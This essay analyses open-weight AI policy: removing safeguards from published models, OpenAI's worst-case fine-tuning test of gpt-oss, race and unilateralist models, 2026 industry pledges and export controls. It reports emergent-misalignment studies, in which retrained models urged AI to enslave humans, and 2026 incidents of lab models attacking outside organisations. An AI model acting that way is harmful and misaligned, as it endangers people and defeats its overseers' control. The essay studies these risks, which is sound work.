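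Developers releasing open weights could delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest of the model. Anthropic has mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. However, it would help only if developers chose to use it, and it would not help if somebody stole the complete model before the modules were removed.

### Testing the worst case before release

Even if developers can't guarantee that safeguards will survive, they can test how dangerous a model would be without them. Most developers test only the version they plan to publish, and a low score may just mean that the model refused to answer. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model using its best internal training methods.

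Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from public competitions.

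The biology training made a considerable difference, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The retrained model was slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on one internal biology test and worse on the others. It answered written questions very well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's best open-weight model with a browser.

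The hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that its internal safety group reviewed these results and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability. A model at that level would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then published the weights.

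This is probably the most informative kind of test a developer can run before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one. The result will still go out of date, because the developer only gets to test once and attackers can wait for better tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that more elaborate software around the model could have improved its performance. An attacker might also gain something by teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

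Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models can also hide a gradual rise in total risk. OpenAI was partly reassured about releasing gpt-oss because similar models were already available, so the release would add little risk. Every later developer can make the same argument, but if each release adds 5% to what the public can already do, fifteen releases will double it. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

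### Whether a model without safeguards is malicious

A model that has lost its refusals obeys any user, but nothing in the experiments above suggests that it wants to cause harm. Other experiments suggest that retraining can also change a model's character. The best-known case is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics.

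The retrained model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tried.

Training on the same insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the examples gave a good reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. The code alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the misalignment. A plausible interpretation is that the model generalised from the apparent malice of an assistant that secretly sabotages its users.

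Betley and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests much more often than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Removing a model's refusals therefore appears to be largely separate from making it malicious. The thousands of "uncensored" open-weight models in circulation are presumably mostly obedient, which still makes them dangerous when used by people who want to cause harm.

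Later work found easier ways to produce the effect and to reverse it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

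None of these experiments shows that a retrained model will form a harmful plan and pursue it over days or weeks. That is much harder than giving a malicious answer to a question, and the insecure-code model answered most questions normally. The problem also affects hosted models, since Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. But when a model's weights are open, nobody supervises the retraining. A careless user could publish a model with harmful tendencies without noticing them. A user who did notice could apparently correct them with little effort, if they wanted to.

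### Why developers publish weights anyway

Publishing weights has large benefits for both developers and their customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek as well-known publishers. A company that trails the frontier can use free weights to win customers who would otherwise pay the leader. Axios reports that Kimi K3, for example, costs a fraction of what the best US models do. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the chief executives of Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir have argued that customers could control their costs by running open models in their own data centres.

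Other companies gain from open models without selling any. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of AI would increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia.

Another reason to use an open model is independence. A provider or its government can cut off access to a hosted model, but nobody can recall a downloaded one, which makes it attractive to foreign governments and to businesses that depend on it. Users also dislike some of the limits that providers set. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

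Researchers, including those who study safety, also benefit from open weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *Deep Ignorance* was published with its models so that others could examine how filtering had changed them. Much of what is known about removing safeguards comes from experiments by people who had access to model weights.

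These interests came together in the Nvidia letter of 24 July 2026, published while the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers. The letter urged the US government not to impose premature restrictions on open models. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories at the launch; by 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories want customers to be able to switch suppliers, keep control of their data and avoid paying frontier prices for routine work. They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem.

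Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rivals in closed models, signed over the weekend after the launch. Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

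Amodei argues against banning US companies from using Chinese open models, partly because he thinks a ban would do nothing about criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about safety. They argue that openness lets many people find and fix a model's weaknesses, and that broad access helps defenders. Anthropic considers the opposite at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants tests before release to settle the question. For open weights, these tests would have to resemble the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because testing only the unmodified model would reveal little about what people could turn it into. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese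 Communist Party would need to agree to it. He thinks the party might agree, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

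## Whether equal rules would stop every developer from releasing

Premise 3 of the argument is that, among many developers with a given capability, at least one will eventually release the weights or lose them. Equal rules could prevent this only by making every developer very unlikely to do either. Whether the rules can do that depends on how many developers there are, how much they influence each other, and how many of them the rules cover.

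### The chance of at least one release

Suppose N developers can build a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a probability p of releasing or losing its weights in a given year. If these events are independent across developers, the chance that all of them keep their weights private that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases or loses its weights is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

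Nobody has measured p, each developer's yearly chance of a release, so these numbers are illustrative. With 20 developers and a p of 5%, the chance of at least one release is 64% a year. If equal rules cut p to 1%, that chance falls to 18%, and the average wait for the first release rises from about a year and a half to five and a half years. But the risk builds up over time, so the chance of a release within five years is still 63%. Reducing that to 10% would require a p of about 0.1%.

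The rules might also not cover every developer. If two developers outside the rules each have a 20% chance of releasing in a given year, and the other 18 each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one releases is 47% a year. Most of this comes from the two outsiders, who would produce a 36% chance even if the other 18 never released anything.

| Developers (illustrative) | Chance of a release in one year | Within five years |
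|---|---|---|
| 20 at 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20 at 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 18 at 1% and 2 at 20% | 47% | 96% |
| 18 at 0% and 2 at 20% | 36% | 89% |
| 3 at 1% | 3% | 14% |

The last row is closer to the situation when only a few companies have a new capability. Equal rules work best then, because regulators have few developers to bind and know who they are. As training gets cheaper, N grows, and the newcomers may include groups that no regulator has heard of.

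The total chance of a release approaches 100% if the yearly chance stays above some fixed level greater than zero, but a release isn't certain if the yearly chance falls fast enough. If it started at 18% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 32%. So someone who rejects premise 3 needs a reason to expect the yearly chance to keep falling. Such a reason would be hard to find for a fixed capability, since the number of people who can build it tends to rise.

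### When developers' decisions are linked

Real developers don't decide independently. If all 20 always made the same choice, a p of 5% would give a 5% chance of a release in a given year, not 64%. Weaker correlation lowers the chance less. Suppose that in half of all years new evidence makes release look dangerous and p is 1%, while in the other half the evidence is reassuring and p is 9%. The average p is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release in a given year falls to about 52%, because releases are concentrated in the reassuring years.

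Equal rules link decisions too, so they can lower the chance of a release by more than the average p suggests. But if a regulator's test misses a dangerous ability, every developer with a similar model may pass the test. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a related complaint that the regulator is the single point of failure in one plan for regulation.

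Developers also imitate each other, which can raise or lower p. One release can make the next easier to justify, as it did for gpt-oss. Dario Amodei describes a more cautious kind of imitation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. This probably works best on companies that compete for the same staff and care about the same reputation. A developer in another country, or one that wants to be known for openness, has less reason to follow.

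### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Some developers would release a harmful model even if all of them cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own judgement, the person most optimistic about the action decides for everyone.

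In their model, an action has a true value V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each agent estimates V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that one agent wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would mistakenly act about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. No agent in the model is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, even though the average would be a good guide.

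One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was bad for democracy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 was more clearly a mistake, and many other people there could have done the same.

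The dispute between Anthropic and the signatories of the Nvidia letter is partly about V*, and the model doesn't settle who is right. If releasing a particular AI model does more good than harm, it helps to have many developers, because somebody will release it even if the others are too cautious. A supporter of open weights could therefore accept all the mathematics and deny that V* is negative. The real p could also be lower than in the model, since developers read much of the same evidence, or higher, since release can be profitable.

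### Ways to lift the curse

Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can be slow, may not produce agreement, and sometimes involves sharing dangerous information. A laboratory that has found a way to make a weapon with an open-weight model can't safely publish the details to persuade everyone else.

A developer can also discount its own optimism. If it is about to do something that every other capable developer has declined to do, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, each agent should act only if its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. The post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that agents who reason this way largely avoid the problem. But to do so, each developer must estimate how many others there are and trust them to be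 just as careful.

The remaining option is to defer to a group decision. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias towards acting, although the decision then depends on one person's judgement. A majority vote is better because a single outlier can't determine the result, and in their five-agent example it comes close to the best possible outcome.

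Equal rules can enforce this kind of deference, but most laws are national. The 2013 version points out that if developers defer to their own governments, the nation with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. The N in the formula is then the number of countries, which is smaller than the number of developers but still more than one.

The curse also works in reverse, since one party can block an action that needs everyone's consent. A single permanent member can veto a resolution in the United Nations Security Council, and a treaty that every signatory must ratify fails if one refuses. A worldwide rule against releasing some kind of model faces both problems, because any one country can permit a release or keep the rule from being worldwide by refusing to join.

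Deference also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if people had always followed their advice, the result might have been worse, since a lot of progress came from people who defied the consensus. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones, or that humanity may have been lucky.

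They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The officials who had access to the papers would probably have voted against leaking them, though the public might not have. Similarly, if the frontier AI laboratories voted on whether anyone should publish model weights, most of the voters would be companies that sell access to closed models.

### How a race erodes caution

The curse arises without any rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the effect of rivalry as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster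 with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, so the extra danger also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

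With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, this gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the runner-up, and almost none when it is only just ahead. In the example with μ = e = 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety,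 and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change follows a similar logic. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make such a lead rare.

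### What equal rules change in the race

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a regulator in their model, but adding one is simple. If a regulator sets the same level of precautions, s, for every team and all of them obey, precautions no longer affect who wins, so the most capable team does. The probability of disaster is then 1 − s, which is zero at s = 1, regardless of how many teams there are or how much they dislike each other.

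Teams would still be tempted to cheat, most strongly when all the others are careful. With μ = e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, if four of five teams obey a rule of total safety, the fifth does best by reducing its safety to about 61%. It then wins about 59% of the time, and the overall probability of disaster is about 23%.

That is bad, but far better than the 80% without a rule. In a race, a rule that binds four teams out of five is valuable because only the winner's precautions matter. Keeping weights private depends on the precautions of every developer, including a company that never leads the race. Equal rules that miss a developer should therefore do more to prevent a reckless race than to keep weights private.

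The model also implies that inspectors monitoring compliance should ideally report on each company's precautions but not on the capabilities of its unreleased models. Companies need to know that their rivals are taking precautions, or they will suspect cheating. They don't need to know their rivals' capabilities, and that knowledge could make a close race more dangerous.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. In the race model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by k units instead, the probability of disaster would be 1 − μ/(ken). For five teams with μ = e = 1, halving the tax reduces the risk from 80% to 60%. At a fifth of the original tax, all the teams choose full safety without any rule.

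Governments can make every developer accept the alignment tax, or researchers can make it small enough that developers accept it willingly. Amodei hopes that other companies will voluntarily adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Some precautions, such as the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, already require little computing power.

The same rule can burden companies very differently. A hosted provider might only need better monitoring, while an open-weight developer might have to keep its weights private. A company that attracts users mainly with free weights would then lose most of its business. Equal rules remove the advantage of being less careful than a rival, but they don't make compliance equally attractive to everyone.

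People who download a model can avoid the alignment tax by removing the model's refusals. Rules for developers can only affect whether those people get the weights.

### Releases that competition does not explain

Equal rules help most when a developer takes a risk because it fears that a rival will. If every developer must spend two months testing a model, none loses ground by doing so. A trailing company that publishes weights to undercut the leader is also competing, but not out of fear of a less careful rival. Binding the leader to the same rule doesn't reduce that motive, so only the prohibition and its penalties can stop the company.

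Some people publish out of conviction. Howard thinks restricting access to AI is itself dangerous, much as the staff of *The Progressive* thought nuclear secrecy was. A law can penalise people for acting on such a belief without changing the belief. Governments may also favour release, for instance to spread their own country's technology or weaken a foreign competitor, and those that do would presumably not adopt a rule against it.

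Careless developers may lose weights they never meant to release. Equal rules can reduce this risk by requiring good security and outside audits, but even companies with strong reasons to be careful make mistakes. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during the companies' own tests. Neither incident leaked weights, but both showed that controls at leading laboratories can fail.

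Thieves don't follow the rules that bind developers, but a common security standard would still make theft harder. It would be especially useful for smaller companies, which might otherwise spend little on security.

A rough calculation shows how much these other causes could matter. Suppose each of 20 developers has a 5% chance per year of releasing unaligned AI, with competition accounting for three percentage points and everything else for two. If equal rules eliminated the competitive part, each developer would still have a 2% chance per year. The chance of at least one release would be 33% in a year and 87% over five years. Rules that deal only with competition would therefore delay a release without making it unlikely.

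### The pledges of 2026

In 2026, leading developers began to ask for common limits on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up AI research, and that a more capable group of models behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

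Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. It couldn't do the rest alone, and Amodei noted that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support.

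In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. The two governments whose agreement matters most were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

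On 29 September, Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign.

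The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so the signatories could all comply while holding their models to different standards. None of the accord's four commitments prohibits publishing weights. It is better understood as a promise to write common rules later, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that might eventually become law.

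By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted more. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards so that cautious laboratories are not at a disadvantage. In September, OpenAI had faced the problem that the race model describes when it paused some of its work, weakening its competitive position, without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

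Amodei's second essay, published on the same day, sets out principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

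Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own. Mynavi News reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so it could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

This is some evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, because a company with a small lead voluntarily gave up part of it. But not all of Anthropic's rivals slowed down with it. Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Six weeks may be close to the most a company will give up without a rule that binds its competitors.

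Some critics doubt that the leading companies should design such a rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Le Pogam likewise worries that rules for frontier laboratories would let established companies shut out newcomers. In the race model, a common safety level favours the most capable team, since no other team can overtake it by taking risks.

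Others doubt that the rules would have much effect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but expects that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being careful. A requirement that applies equally to every company could therefore constrain only those that take it seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own use. He also says evaluators have not received the full access employees have, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

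### Who the rules leave out

The United States had no general federal law of this kind by the end of November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled. That could change after January, when Democrats take control of Congress, although the White House may resist. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

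Existing laws don't cover every developer. The European Union's AI Act, like SB 53, relies on a training-compute threshold. It presumes that general-purpose models above the threshold carry systemic risk, although the European Commission can designate other models. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A fixed compute threshold covers less and less as training methods improve. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability takes ten times the threshold compute to train today. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold in about two years. More developers would then be able to build such models, but the law would no longer cover them unless legislators lowered the threshold or regulators designated the models separately.

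Amodei's proposals apply to companies at or near the frontier. Such rules have a similar weakness, because a capability can be dangerous long after it has stopped being new. His idea of matching safeguards to a model's capability would avoid this problem if legislators applied it to every developer whose model reached a given level, however far behind the leaders.

The largest gap in the rules is between countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as great as Amodei believes, rules can't apply only to a group of democracies, and it calls for a United Nations process on verification. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two countries had made some progress at a summit, and Amodei welcomed their plan for a hotline to report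 incidents, but a hotline would not bind any developer.

None of the accord's six signatories is Chinese, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai regularly publish the weights of strong models. A 20% yearly chance of release is probably far too low an estimate for a capability that one of them can match. If one developer outside the rules has a 90% chance of publishing, the chance that someone publishes is at least 90%, however careful the others are.

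## Enforcing limits on who may use a model

Premise 4 of the argument is that no authority can enforce restrictions on every developer. Even if that is true and somebody publishes a dangerous model, governments could still try to limit who uses it. They would have to control the model's users, or the companies those users depend on.

### Where access can be blocked

A model can pass through several hands on its way to a user, and each of them gives somebody a chance to refuse.

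| Where | Who can enforce a limit | How people get round it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | False identities, resold or stolen accounts | Other developers' models |
| Publication of weights | The developer's own government | Publishing before a rule takes effect, staying just under a threshold, leaks | Developers in other countries, and everything already published |
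| Download sites | The site's owner and its government | Other sites, file-sharing networks, renamed copies | Copies that people already have |
| Cloud providers | The provider and its government | Front companies, less careful providers | People with their own hardware |
| Business users | Regulators, auditors, government buyers | Products that contain an undisclosed model | Criminals and private individuals |
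| Private machines | Police who already suspect somebody | Keeping quiet | Nearly everyone |

Enforcement generally gets harder further down the table. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an order to one of them can affect millions of users, whereas nobody has a list of the people who keep a model at home.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for every customer.

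Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States. A provider that knows its customers only by email address and credit card can't distinguish a French student in Chicago, who needed a licence, from an American tourist in Paris, who didn't. It was also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it, which the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog discussed the same month.

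The order lasted 24 days at most. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, the Commerce Department had revoked it by 6 July, which cleared the way for Anthropic to restore the models.

OpenAI avoided a shutdown in a different way. Shortly after the directive, it agreed to let the government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports. A list of approved customers is much easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners, because the provider only has to check whether a name is on it. However, officials have to examine each applicant, which is feasible for a few hundred companies but probably not for millions of individuals. They also end up choosing which companies may use the best model. Neither measure gave developers a level playing field, because each applied to only one company.

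The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off access to a hosted model quickly and completely. It is also evidence that the cutoff can be very imprecise, because Americans lost access under an order aimed at foreigners.

None of this applies to published weights, which keep working without their developer's cooperation. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive. If the Chinese government had ordered Z.ai a week later to keep foreigners from using the model, Z.ai could have blocked them only from its own service and download page.

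GLM-5.2 also gave Anthropic customers who had lost access an alternative. R Street Institute puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models. That is probably too generous, since the US government's testers found it about six months behind, but even at that distance it is a decent substitute for customers who would otherwise have no model.

### China's draft controls on publication

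A developer's own government is best placed to stop a release, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if people consider models as strong as Mythos risky, China won't want them to be open either. In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option reported was barring public release.

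On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of things that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the rule for large models. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

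- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which here means much the same as weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked existing models against these thresholds. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model seemed to have reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model did, though their next ones might. The ranking test could cover many more models, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and it mentions safety, training efficiency and volume of use as well as performance.

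The size threshold is fairly easy to avoid. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so one could stop at 1.9 trillion. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. The ranking test has a different weakness because it moves with the frontier. A small model that ranks eighth this year and thirtieth next year would no longer be covered, even without losing any of its abilities.

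The exemptions matter more than the thresholds, though. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release. For new open-source releases of licensed technology, the ministry promises automatic licences, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that exports could go ahead once registered. So a developer that wants to publish a three-trillion-parameter model could apparently do so after telling the ministry.

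Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through Chinese companies' apps and online services. Putting such a model on servers abroad would need a licence, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says a Chinese provider using its own overseas infrastructure could get one automatically. These rules seem to restrict who holds the technology more than who can use it, and ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protection of intellectual property.

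The draft is stricter about hacking, and would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin mentions automatic licences only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. It is unclear whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking.

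Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this covers licensing model weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relays an account affiliated with Chinese state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration was not much of an obstacle for them, since they completed it within six days of the requirement taking effect.

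The consultation ran until 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled, while registration continued. The final version could be tighter or looser than the draft, and the "automatic" licences could be less automatic in practice. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks that the practical meaning of immediate clearance is unclear and that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

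Developers already seem to be reacting to the draft. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. The draft may not be the only reason. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, and keeping the weights private also helps a company sell access. It is unclear how well the reductions would survive if someone with a copy of the model retrained it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told the reporters that removing offensive material from training is cost-effective but "not perfect".

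In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. If the shift happened, it would be a serious problem for premise 4. Beijing has authority over DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, so a firm ban would stop most of the developers who now publish weights close to the frontier. The premise is much weaker if "all of these developers" means a dozen companies in two or three countries than if it means hundreds of groups around the world. But the draft still encourages open release, and cheaper training will make "a dozen companies in two or three countries" a less accurate description every year.

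### Download sites and rented servers

Once a model's weights are public, most people get them from a few popular websites. A site that deletes a model would also have to find the retrained and renamed copies, and people can still share the files directly.

Running a large model is harder than copying it. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding its weights alone would therefore take 35 H100s, which would cost something like a million dollars. Most people who want to run the strongest open models have to rent chips instead, and a cloud provider can refuse to host a particular model or ask who the customer is.

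Cloud providers are probably the most useful place to block the use of very large models after release, but this approach has large gaps. Providers don't normally look at what their customers compute, and many customers would leave if they did. Anyone willing to look needs to find only one careless provider in another country. Compressed versions and smaller models need fewer chips, and the small ones don't need the cloud.

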